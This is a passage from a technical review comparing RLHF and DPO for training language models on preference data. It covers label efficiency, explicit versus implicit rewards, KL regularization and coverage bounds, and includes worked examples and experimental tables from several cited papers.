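Suppose β = 1 and the next token ends the response, with a reward of either 2 or 0. If the reference policy produces the good ending half the time, the current token has a q of 1.43. If it produces the good ending only 10% of the time, q falls to 0.49. The rewards of the finished responses are the same in both cases, so a reward model would have the same target. The policy has to learn both how good each ending is and how likely the reference model is to produce it. DPO may also need more labels as a result, but this extra demand can leave the policy too weak even with unlimited labels.

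Reward models are often smaller than policies, which counts against an advantage for RLHF. Shi and colleagues give the example of an early OpenAI system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. In part of their analysis, they assume that the policy can express every reward that the reward model can. This assumption rules out the case in their table that favours RLHF, because if the reward model could express the true reward, the policy's implicit reward could too, and the policy could therefore express π⋆. The remaining cases are a tie, an advantage for DPO, or no fixed ranking.

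Comparing parameter counts is not enough to tell whether this assumption holds, because a small network that scores whole responses may express a reward that a much larger policy cannot reproduce token by token. No finite network is likely to express people's preferences exactly, so in real training both models are probably too weak, and either method can perform better. In practice, the result depends on which model makes the more harmful errors.

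Developers could test this by fitting a reward model and a DPO policy to the same pairs, then asking judges to compare new responses from both final policies. This would show whether the explicit or the implicit reward better predicts the judges' choices. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the original dataset is not enough, because Shi and colleagues show that the final policy depends on the squared error in reward differences, averaged over the responses that policy produces.

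Changing the number of labels can help distinguish a weak model from a lack of data. An error that persists as labels are added suggests that the model cannot express its target, especially if training more layers or using a larger network reduces the error. Changing the mix of pairs can also help. When labels are plentiful and follow the Bradley-Terry model, the mix should make little difference to a policy that can express π⋆, so if DPO's results change substantially, the policy may be too weak.

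After RLHF, developers could also check whether the policy has reached the optimum for its reward model. At the optimum for an unrestricted policy, the learned reward minus β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) is the same for every response to a prompt, as it was for A, B and C. Developers could sample several responses to each prompt and measure how much this quantity varies. A large variation would mean that the policy had not reached this optimum. Longer training or a better optimizer should reduce the variation if optimization is the problem, but a policy that is too weak would need more capacity.

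## Does a separate reward model need fewer labels?

Training a separate reward model seems to help, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. With a limited number of labels, two-stage RLHF seems to start at a disadvantage. DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, while RLHF trains it on scores from a reward model fitted to those pairs. The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, implies that the reward model can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any. Sampling new responses adds none either, because their scores come from a reward model trained on the same pairs.

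Swamy and colleagues first show that a separate reward model cannot help when it can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit rewards. In this case, RLHF and DPO perform equally well with unlimited labels, as in Shi and colleagues' comparison. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods also have the same solutions on any finite dataset, however small it is or however poorly it covers the possible responses. The proof assumes that optimization is exact and, when there is a reference policy, that the policy can express the best unrestricted fit to the data.

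Developers often start the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint, which comes close to this case. The theory would then predict roughly equal results.

### A comparison on the same pairs

Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction by training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. The policies and reward models started from the same fine-tuned model and trained on the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons. They used the DPO loss for both methods to avoid comparing PPO with DPO. In the two-stage runs, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy then trained on the best and worst as a new preference pair.

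A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge and three random seeds.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Win rate, 1.4B (%) | Win rate, 2.8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on human pairs, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO on human pairs, two passes | 52.2 | not tested |
| Pairs ranked by the reward model, one pass | 56.1 | 60.8 |
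| One pass on human pairs, then one on ranked pairs | 59.3 | 59.4 |

After one pass, the reward model added about six points at both sizes, with the same number of updates and no extra human labels. That is much less than the 25-point gap between RLHF and DPO that Yun and colleagues found on this task. Swamy and colleagues tuned offline DPO extensively and found that a low learning rate helped it considerably.

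The last row is harder to reconcile with the theory. The reward model improved a policy that had already trained on the same human labels. For the smaller model, the gain was 9.6 points, compared with only 2.5 from a second pass of ordinary DPO.

Swamy and colleagues describe the training data as the only difference between the offline and two-stage runs, but their implementation notes list others. The two-stage runs sampled summaries at a temperature of 0.1 and multiplied the policy's logits, its raw scores for each token, by ten to match that temperature. This scaling changes how much a given update moves the implicit rewards. The new pairs also contrast the best and worst of 25 summaries, so they may give a clearer signal than two summaries that happened to be in the human dataset.

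### Judging may be simpler than generating

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that a good reward function is often simpler than the policy that maximizes it. In their maze example, a reward model can learn from a modest set of comparisons that any path that reaches the goal without crossing a wall beats any path that doesn't. A policy has to learn the right direction in every cell, so its labels must cover every cell. They call this difference a generation-verification gap, with the policy as the generator and the reward model as the verifier.

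If the reward is simple, a reward model may need few labels to learn it. Reinforcement learning then finds the optimal policy for that reward, which takes computation but no more labels. Two-stage RLHF therefore only has to use labels to choose among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO has to choose among all the policies the network can express.

Suppose a network can express a million policies, of which 100 are optimal for simple rewards. In Yun and colleagues' bounds, the amount to learn depends on the natural logarithm of the number of candidate policies, which falls from 13.8 to 4.6 if only those 100 are considered. Swamy and colleagues prove that two-stage RLHF finds the best-fitting policy in the smaller set, provided that the policy network can express every policy in that set.

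However, a reward model the same size as the policy could also express complicated rewards. The explanation must therefore also assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to express complicated ones. A good deal of research supports this assumption, including work showing that gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights. But Swamy and colleagues do not measure how complicated the reward or the policy is in their task.

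Experiments with models of different sizes provide indirect evidence. When a 6.9-billion-parameter policy wrote up to 25 summaries and a reward model picked one, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one. Larger reward models did not help a small policy either, while larger policies did better.

This fits the idea of a simple reward, but it has other possible explanations. All the reward models were trained on the same labels, and there may have been too few for the larger ones to do better. Picking the best of 25 responses is also only mild optimization, with a KL from the original policy of at most about 2.3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger reward models let policies optimize further before quality fell, but this advantage may not show at such a small KL.

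### Other explanations for the lead

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) concluded that responses from the current policy are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model labels those responses, so they contain no new information about people's preferences. In theory, one could compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling anything.

An ideal learner would gain nothing from a reward model trained on the same stored pairs, but DPO does not extract everything those pairs contain. Using the reward model to label new responses directs the updates to text that the policy is likely to produce, even if the labels rest on old information. In Fisch and colleagues' offline experiments, an explicit reward model gave no clear lead over DPO when the labels were unbiased, which also suggests that the benefit comes from the new responses.

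Another possibility is that redundant samples make the optimization easier, just as extra digits make a Sudoku quicker to solve even when the original digits determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added prompts from the supervised fine-tuning data, which nearly tripled the number of ranked pairs. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. The first batch may already have supplied most of the benefit, so this explanation remains possible. But the small gains suggest that extra unlabeled prompts, which could reduce the policy term in Yun and colleagues' bound, have little practical value on this task.

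Reward models might also make better use of varied data. Human labelers compared summaries from many models, so the researchers built a narrower dataset of summary pairs from their own fine-tuned model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. On these pairs, the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 56.8% with DPO. One pass on pairs ranked by the reward model gave 58.8%, and adding that pass after DPO gave 65.2%.

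Swamy and colleagues emphasize the last figure because the reward model still improved the DPO policy by more than eight points. But the gap between the two one-pass runs fell from 6.4 points to 2.0 once DPO also trained on the starting model's own summaries, so much of the original lead may have come from the source of the responses. GPT-4o was both the labeller and the final judge in this experiment, which had no two-pass DPO run to compare with the 65.2%.

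They also doubt that DPO's weaker control over drift explains the whole lead. Both sets of runs used the same form of regularization, and an explicit KL penalty improved DPO in earlier work but did not close the gap.

### Tasks where judging is no easier

If the generation-verification explanation is right, a reward model should give little or no advantage on tasks where judging is as complicated as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

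In one experiment, the model had to summarize each post in two words. This is close to the single-token case, where a simple normalization of the rewards gives the optimal policy, with no planning over later tokens. GPT-4o generated the training pairs, chose the winners and judged the results. DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, and further training with the reward model raised it to 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 points on full summaries.

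The other task had a more complicated true reward, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. The models could not see the human summary. A perfect reward model would in effect have to store the human summaries for all the posts, and a model that stored them could also generate them. DPO scored 0.354, further training with the reward model scored 0.352, and a second pass of DPO scored 0.358.

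Both results match the prediction and are the best evidence for this explanation, but rival explanations predict them too. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full ones, so stored pairs cover more of what the policy might write, and new responses should matter less. In the ROUGE-L task, DPO's training pairs were already the best and worst of 25 samples from the starting model, so DPO had two of the advantages that the two-stage runs had in the main experiment. The reward model may also have predicted ROUGE-L poorly, because the post alone gives limited information about the exact words someone used to summarize it. Shi and colleagues cite one of these null results to support a different claim, that new responses do little for DPO when the policy is too weak.

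### Bounds that count features

Nika and colleagues estimate the effect of the number of labels directly, in the simplified setting of weighted feature sums. A reward has d_R weights to learn and a policy has d_P. They measure error as the average true reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy, without subtracting a KL penalty. If both models can express their targets and the optimization is exact, the error due to having only n labels is of order

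√(d_R / n) for RLHF, and d_P / (βn) for DPO

Both methods can also lose reward because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy. This loss is at most about βK, where K is the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. In this theory, RLHF can remove the loss by setting β to zero, but DPO cannot because β is in the denominator of the other term in its bound. DPO's implicit reward is β times a log-probability ratio, so at β = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the reward difference between two responses changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of 2.7.

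DPO therefore needs a compromise value of β. Its total error, βK + d_P/(βn), is smallest when β = √(d_P/(Kn)), where it equals 2√(K·d_P/n). The table uses invented values of d_R = d_P = 100 and K = 2 and omits all constants.

| Labels | RLHF with β = 0 | DPO's label error, β = 0.1 | DPO's total error, β = 0.1 | DPO's total error, best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.89 |
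| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 here, so DPO's bounds for 1,000 labels guarantee almost nothing.

At a fixed β, DPO's label error shrinks faster than RLHF's, and the two are equal at 10,000 labels in this example. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better with few labels and DPO with very many, if the losses from the penalty are similar. But at β = 0.1, even a million labels are of limited use to DPO, because the loss from the penalty is still 0.20. If β shrinks as labels accumulate, both errors fall in proportion to 1/√n, and the main remaining difference is between d_R and d_P. A smaller β also requires more computation. The bound on DPO's optimization error after t steps of gradient descent contains the factor (1 − β/n)^t, so dividing β by ten means roughly ten times as many steps for the same reduction.

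Which method has the lower error bound depends on n, β, the two feature counts, and a separate factor in each full bound for how well the data cover the relevant features. When the reward model and the policy use the same features, both methods learn the same weights and, at the same β, return the same policy, so their actual errors are equal. Shi and colleagues point out that sample complexity does not differ in this linear setting. The two formulas can still differ because they come from separate analyses that treat β differently.

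RLHF would have an advantage only if d_R were smaller than d_P. Nika and colleagues think this is more likely in multi-step decision problems, where each choice affects the next situation. For language models, it isn't obvious what to count for d_R and d_P, since the reward model and the policy often have almost the same number of parameters.

### A sparse reward that becomes dense

Shi and colleagues construct a task in which both models have the same number of weights but the reward model has an easier target. Each response has two tokens, a followed by b, and each token has d features. The reward has one part for each token:

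- The part for a depends on only k of its features, where k is much smaller than d.
- The part for b is a single feature with a known weight. The value of that feature depends partly on b and partly on a weighted sum of all d features of a.

The reward model takes the complete response as input, so the feature for b supplies the second part directly. The model only has to learn the k nonzero weights for a.

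The policy has to choose a before b. When it chooses b, a contributes the same amount to the second part for every candidate, so that contribution cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The policy can account for it only when choosing a. This is the extra burden from the previous section, that the value of an early token depends on what may follow. Suppose there are four features, the reward weights for a are (2, 0, 0, 0), and the contribution of a to the second part has weights (0.3, −0.5, 0.2, 0.4). The policy then has to learn their sum, (2.3, −0.5, 0.2, 0.4), which has no zero weights.

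Shi and colleagues measure the average squared error in the reward differences between the two responses in each training pair.

| Model | Training method | Order of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Search for the best k features | At most k log d / n |
| Reward model | Penalty on the total size of the weights | At most √(k log d / n) |
| DPO policy | Ordinary logistic loss | At most d / n |
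| DPO policy | Any method | At least d / n, once n is of order d² or more |

Unlike the bounds of Yun and colleagues, this result includes a lower limit on DPO's error, so it can prove that one method needs more labels. The proven advantage may be modest, however. If 50 of 1,000 features matter (k = 50, d = 1,000), k log d is about 345, so DPO would need roughly three times as many labels if the constants were equal. This 5% share is realistic, because Shi and colleagues cite research in which effective reward models on frozen features used between 4.2% and 7.5% of them. At the same share, the ratio falls to about two when d = 10,000. The ratio becomes large only when very few features matter, such as 5 out of 1,000, where it is about 29.

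The advantage also depends on the special training methods. An exact search for the best 50 of 1,000 features would have to check about 10⁸⁵ combinations. Penalizing the weights is practical, but its guarantee is much weaker. When d = 1,000, DPO's lower limit applies only from about a million labels, and with that many labels the penalty method's bound is 0.019, compared with 0.001 for DPO. So only the search method has a proven advantage. Developers usually train reward models with the ordinary logistic loss, for which the standard guarantee is also of order d/n. To benefit from sparsity, such a reward model would need the kind of built-in preference for simple functions that Swamy and colleagues assume.

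Shi and colleagues make several other assumptions to isolate the effect:

- Both models already have the correct weights for the second token.
- In every training response, the second token repeats the first.
- The differences between paired responses vary by a similar amount in every direction of the feature space.
- Responses have exactly two tokens. The theorems do not directly extend to three or more, although the argument about early tokens does.

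The result for the final policies is weaker than the one for the rewards. In the example with d = 1,000 and k = 50, the lower bound on the value lost by DPO exceeds the upper bound for RLHF only below about three million labels, again ignoring constants. The lower bound holds only with a million labels or more, so the theorem establishes a difference in policy quality over a narrow range at most.

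### How well the two kinds of reward generalize

Shi and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward on PKU-SafeRLHF, using between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs. They trained the same fine-tuned GPT-2-large model either with DPO or as a reward model with a new output layer. One set of labels recorded which response was better, and the other recorded which was safer. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both sets of labels. All the models fitted at least 85% of their training pairs, so a failure to learn the training data does not fully explain the difference.

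This is direct evidence that explicit rewards use labels more efficiently, but the model was small and the study didn't test whether sparsity is the reason. It also compared rewards rather than the resulting policies. Swamy and colleagues compared final policies, but with only one size of human dataset. Measuring how many labels a reward model saves would require training both kinds of policy on datasets of several sizes and comparing how many pairs each needs to reach the same quality.

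In the summarization experiment, Swamy and colleagues measured the likelihood each kind of reward assigned to human choices in held-out pairs. A model that always predicts 50% would score 0.5. They also trained an intermediate version whose reward is the policy's scaled log-probability, with no reference policy.

| Reward | Likelihood, 1.4B | Likelihood, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
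| Log-probability without a reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Explicit reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

Likelihood depends on confidence as well as ranking. A DPO policy that ranked every pair correctly but by small margins would also score just above 0.5, and small margins are likely with the low β and learning rate in these runs. Using each reward to choose the best of several new summaries avoids this problem, because only the ranking matters. The three kinds of reward came out in the same order on that test when the number of summaries was large, whether the summaries came from the fine-tuned model or the DPO policy. The explicit reward's advantage was therefore not due only to confidence.

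Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. The separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward fitted the training data about equally well, but the implicit reward did worse when the test data came from a different distribution. Across five such tests, its accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower in the worst case.

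In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a cause: implicit rewards rely more than explicit ones on superficial cues from individual tokens. An explicit reward model computes its score from its internal representation of the whole response, so two paraphrases with similar representations get similar scores. An implicit reward is a sum over the tokens in the response. If training makes "yes" more likely as the first word of an answer, the other possible first words, including "certainly", must together become less likely, so the implicit reward of an equally good answer that starts with "certainly" can fall. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Razin's group with Gemma, Qwen and Llama models in which DPO learned the reward less well than an explicit reward model did.

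Razin and colleagues also challenge the idea that implicit rewards do worse because a policy must learn to generate good responses before it can rank them correctly. The implicit reward formula supports their objection. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct proof a probability of one in a billion and a wrong proof one in a thousand. If DPO doubles the first probability and halves the second, the correct proof has the higher implicit reward, by β log 4. The policy now ranks the proofs correctly, though it will still almost never write the correct one.

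This does not refute the calculation by Shi and colleagues, which concerns the exact size of reward differences and not just their order. To match those sizes exactly, a policy must learn how good each early token is. But it weakens the general claim that implicit rewards do worse because generating is harder than judging. If they do worse because they rely on particular tokens, explicit reward models could have an advantage even on tasks where judging is as hard as generating, and more varied wording in the training pairs might help DPO.

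### When the advantage disappears

All the explanations for a label saving rely on a difference between what the reward model and the policy learn easily, so adding a reward model does not guarantee a saving. If the reward model's errors favour responses that the policy can easily produce, the second stage of RLHF will increase those errors. One such error is the preference for long answers that Zheng and colleagues found in their reward model.

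Swamy and colleagues note that neither kind of model generalizes very well beyond its training data, given how often policies over-optimize learned rewards. Their explanation also assumes that a simple reward can describe people's choices, which may be false when annotators disagree. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B in two-thirds of comparisons, B beats C equally often, and C beats A equally often. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. With equal numbers of each comparison, the logistic loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal, both for an explicit reward model and for an unrestricted DPO policy. More labels would only bring both methods closer to equal rewards. As a possible remedy, Swamy and colleagues suggest models that compare two responses directly, without scoring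 each one separately.

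## Does it matter that RLHF measures KL on the model's own responses?

Unlike DPO, two-stage RLHF uses a separate reward model and also measures, throughout training, how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. This measure, reverse KL, is an average over the policy's own responses, so RLHF has to keep drawing new samples as training changes the policy.

DPO never measures KL on the model's own responses. Its loss depends only on the two responses in each stored pair, so it doesn't change with how the policy divides the remaining probability among other responses. This is why two very different policies had the same loss in the earlier example, where the data compared only A with B.

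### Probability on responses outside the data

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a starker example. The reference policy produces y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never produces y₃. The dataset contains one pair, in which the judge preferred y₁ to y₂. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

log(1 + (b/a)^β)

This reaches its minimum of zero when b = 0, whatever the value of a, so a policy that produces y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ 90% of the time fits the data perfectly. RLHF can't arrive at that policy. Its optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), so y₃ keeps its reference probability of zero and the model always answers y₁.

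Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy RLHF can reach by fitting its reward model perfectly and optimizing exactly also minimizes the DPO loss. Some policies that minimize the DPO loss, however, are ones RLHF cannot reach. So DPO can also end up with any policy that RLHF could reach by exploiting a flaw in its reward model.

The second half of the theorem depends on the reference policy giving a response zero probability. A language model gives every response some probability, however small, so any policy that minimizes the DPO loss is also the RLHF optimum for some reward that fits the pairs equally well, and the two sets of policies are the same. RLHF is then protected because its reward model is unlikely to give y₃ the enormous score needed for the policy to favor it.

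In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that the reward model and DPO both overvalued some responses missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept such responses rare and learned the optimal policy. They attribute this to PPO's KL penalty.

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object that this kind of counterexample needs a judge who always prefers the same response in a pair, which under the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. Their own counterexample has bounded rewards and a policy whose implicit rewards are nearly correct.

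Suppose y₁ and y₂ have true rewards of 1 and 0, β = 1, and the reference policy is the same as before. The optimal policy has probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0. Now suppose DPO's implicit rewards for y₁ and y₂, after adding the right constant, are both 0.1 too low. The policy's probabilities are then 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The ratio between y₁ and y₂ is still correct, so no number of comparisons between them would reveal the error. But the policy now sometimes produces y₃, which the reference policy never does, so its reverse KL is infinite and its score on the shared objective is minus infinity. With a smaller β, the same error moves more of the probability to y₃, reaching 86% at β = 0.05.

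The infinity again arises because the reference policy gives y₃ zero probability. If the reference policy produced y₃ once in a billion responses, the reverse KL would be about 1.8, compared with 0.1 for the optimal policy. RLHF would detect the drift quickly, since about one sample in ten would be y₃, and each of those would receive a penalty of about 18, while no reward in the example exceeds 1.

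The proof shows that a policy like this can fit the data, but not that training will find it. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, so replacing the logistic loss with a squared one does not solve the problem.

### Covering every policy or only nearby ones

Song and colleagues turn the counterexample into a general comparison by asking how well the labelled responses must represent the policies that training could produce. They assume that the pairs come from the reference policy. Global coverage means that

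π(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ C_global for every policy π and every response y

A policy can put all its probability on one response, so this requires the reference policy to give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C_global. If each token of a 50-token response has a probability of one half, the response's probability is about 10⁻¹⁵, so C_global must be at least 10¹⁵.

Local coverage sets the same kind of limit, but only for policies inside a "KL ball" around the reference policy:

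π(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ C_local for every response y and every policy π with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ K

Let e be the average squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that DPO loses at most order C_global · √e on the shared objective, and that it has no guarantee without global coverage. RLHF loses at most order C_local · √e. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the RLHF optimum stays within a ball of radius K = 2R/β, so the data need to cover only the policies in that ball. C_local is never larger than C_global and can be much smaller.

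RLHF's guarantee depends on the limit on learned rewards. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample would also defeat RLHF if the reward model gave y₃ an infinite score, but they consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalize the scores. DPO has no equivalent step, since its implicit reward is a log-ratio with no natural upper limit. But Song and colleagues also prove that DPO would have the same kind of guarantee as RLHF if it discarded every policy outside the ball. RLHF's advantage in this theory therefore comes from limiting drift, and a separate reward model is only one way to do that.

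Local coverage can also be very poor. Song and colleagues point out that a policy inside the ball can make a response up to exp(K / π(y)) times as likely as the reference policy does. With K = 2, a response that the policy produces 10% of the time could be e²⁰, or almost 500 million, times as likely as under the reference policy. The ball may also be large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.05, its radius is 40, while one of the DPO policies in Song and colleagues' experiments had a measured KL of 45. The theorem proves that RLHF's error is finite where DPO's may not be, but with constants this large it is little help in estimating how many labels either method needs.

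Neural networks generalize between similar responses, but both definitions treat responses as unrelated. Song and colleagues simulated this generalization with 100 responses described by 16 shared features, using 10,000 comparisons among only the first 50. DPO and a simple version of RLHF both raised the probability of the best response, even though it was missing from the data. When the researchers removed the shared features and used 500 separate responses, DPO gave more probability to the half missing from the data, without any evidence about their quality. How much a gap in the data harms DPO therefore depends on whether the network extrapolates correctly across it.

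### Adding an on-policy penalty to DPO

If unmeasured drift holds DPO back, measuring and penalizing it should help. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). Each training step computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs. The policy also generates new responses, and the update lowers the probability of each one in proportion to log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), the correct reverse-KL update that Tang and Munos describe. HyPO needs no reward model and no labels for the new responses.

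They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, with three random seeds, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones.

| Model size | Method | Win rate (%) | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

HyPO reduced the KL by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, and raised the win rates by four and six points. The smaller model's four-point gain is less than twice the standard deviation between seeds. When the researchers trained the larger model for five passes through the data, HyPO also stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did.

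These gains are small compared with RLHF's lead on the same task. Song and colleagues mostly followed the set-up of Gao and colleagues, whose PPO win rates were 5 and 17 points higher than HyPO's. Gao and colleagues' ordinary DPO policy also did better than HyPO at the larger size. Yun and colleagues' preference maximum likelihood, which also penalizes drift on the policy's own samples, gained little over DPO in summarization.

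Song and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, updating only its last four layers.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.10 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| DPO | 7.75 | 28.4 | 30.9 |
| HyPO | 8.09 | 30.7 | 32.2 |

HyPO avoided DPO's decline on MT-Bench and scored about two points higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval. On five tests of knowledge and reasoning, the averages for DPO and HyPO were within 0.2 points of each other. But in the chat experiment, HyPO also penalized long responses and DPO did not, so the KL term may not explain all of the improvement. HyPO took 18 hours to train in this experiment and DPO took three, because generating responses is slow.

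Song and colleagues conclude that their theory may not fully explain why RLHF works. They suggest that an explicit reward model may also generalize better, which fits the comparisons of explicit and implicit rewards by Lin, Razin and their colleagues.

### Faster learning under a KL penalty

In theory, KL regularization can also directly reduce the number of labels needed. Without a KL penalty, the number of labels needed to train a policy within ε of the best possible score generally grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove that with a KL penalty it can grow as 1/(βε), so halving the error takes only twice as many.

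The reason is the shape of the objective near its maximum. Without a penalty, a small error in the learned rewards can change which response the best policy gives, and the reward lost can be as large as the error. With a KL penalty, a small error changes the probabilities only slightly. The objective then falls short of its maximum by β · KL(π ‖ π⋆), as in the derivation of π⋆, and near π⋆ this shortfall grows roughly with the square of the change in probabilities.

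In the first three-response example, with β = 1, overestimating the reward of C by 0.2 lowers the policy's score by 0.0049. Halving the error to 0.1 cuts the loss in score to 0.0012, about a quarter as much. Zhao and colleagues prove that this loss is at most 1/β times the mean squared error in the rewards, taken over responses from a policy that is optimal for some blend of the true and learned rewards. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labels, and so does the loss. If the loss were proportional to the error itself, it would shrink only as 1/√n.

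They also prove that, in the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) labels, so a KL penalty can reduce the number only when ε is smaller than β. The table leaves out all constants and uses β = 0.05.

| Target error ε | 1/ε² | 1/(βε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |

To achieve the faster rate, Zhao and colleagues collect labels in two batches. The first contains responses from the reference policy. They fit a reward model to these labels, compute its optimal policy, and label a second batch of responses from that policy. The total is of the order of

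D²/β² + 1/(βε)

multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. D² measures how much larger a squared reward error can be on some response than on average under the reference policy. Poor coverage makes the first batch larger but not the second. The first batch can still dominate. With β = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and an invented D² of 100, the two terms are 40,000 and 2,000.

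Related results bound regret, the total amount by which a learner's policies fall short of the optimum over T rounds of collecting feedback. Earlier analyses gave regret of order √T. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound of order (1/β) · log T with no assumption about coverage. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. Their algorithm is optimistic, meaning it adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses with little data so that it tries them. The proof uses numerical scores, but they say known techniques extend it to preferences.

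Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that the bonus is unnecessary. Their algorithm fits a reward model to the comparisons so far and uses the optimal policy for that model. This works because the KL penalty keeps every possible optimal policy close enough to the reference policy that it still tries a range of responses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an optimal policy makes each response between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. They also prove that, with a fixed dataset, the same procedure needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε.

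But their bound for fixed datasets also contains a factor of exp(2/β). At β = 1 this is about 7, and at β = 0.1 it is almost 500 million. In their simulations, which had only six possible responses and β = 1, the simple algorithm did nearly as well as the optimistic ones.

All these results compare a policy with π⋆, the best policy for a fixed β, and not with the policy that has the highest true reward. Nika and colleagues show that the penalty can lower true reward by up to about βK, where K is the KL divergence of the highest-reward policy from the reference policy. Getting within ε of the highest true reward may therefore require a β of about ε/K. Substituting this into 1/(βε) gives K/ε², so the faster 1/ε rate no longer holds.

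The results also don't favour RLHF over DPO, because the curvature comes from the objective, which both methods share. Wu and colleagues' procedure for fixed datasets fits rewards with the logistic loss and returns the exact KL-regularized optimum. DPO does the same in one step if its policies correspond one to one with the reward functions in the theory. Zhao and colleagues' examples of the efficiency they want to explain include chatbots trained with DPO and similar methods on fewer than 100,000 samples.

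### When the KL penalty is too weak

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that KL is the wrong penalty for learning from a fixed dataset, whether or not training measures it on the policy's own responses. The table shows the paper's example, which has four possible responses, for a dataset of 10,000 pairs and β = 0.05.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward | Probability with KL penalty | Probability with chi-squared term added |
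|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and acceptable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.999 |
| Common and worthless | 0.4999 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.0003 |
| Rare and excellent | 0.00005 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.0000 |
| Rare and worthless | 0.00005 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.0005 |

In about 14% of datasets of this size, neither rare response appears in any pair. The theory allows only two reward functions, differing in which rare response is excellent, so these datasets cannot distinguish them. If the fit selects the wrong one, the KL-regularized optimum gives the rare, worthless response 69% of the time. That policy's expected true reward is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy and 0.50 for always giving the acceptable response.

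RLHF and DPO both end at this policy because both fit the same wrong reward and find its exact optimum. Measuring the KL on the policy's own responses doesn't help. The reverse KL is 6.4, so the penalty is 0.32, which is less than the expected learned reward of 0.84. A larger β would prevent the mistake but would also limit the policy's improvement when the learned reward is right. In an extended version of the example, Huang and colleagues prove that even the best β leaves a loss of order 1/log n, where n is the number of labels. Halving that loss would require squaring the number of labels.

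The example is a worst case. If the fit had settled on the right reward function, the same policy would have given the excellent response 69% of the time and earned 0.84. If the fit were equally likely to settle on either reward function, the policy would earn 0.50 on average, the same as the cautious policy. Real errors are less likely to balance out, because a policy trained to get high scores tends to produce responses that its reward model overrates.

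Huang and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. Apart from constants, this is

the average of π(y) / π_ref(y) over responses from π

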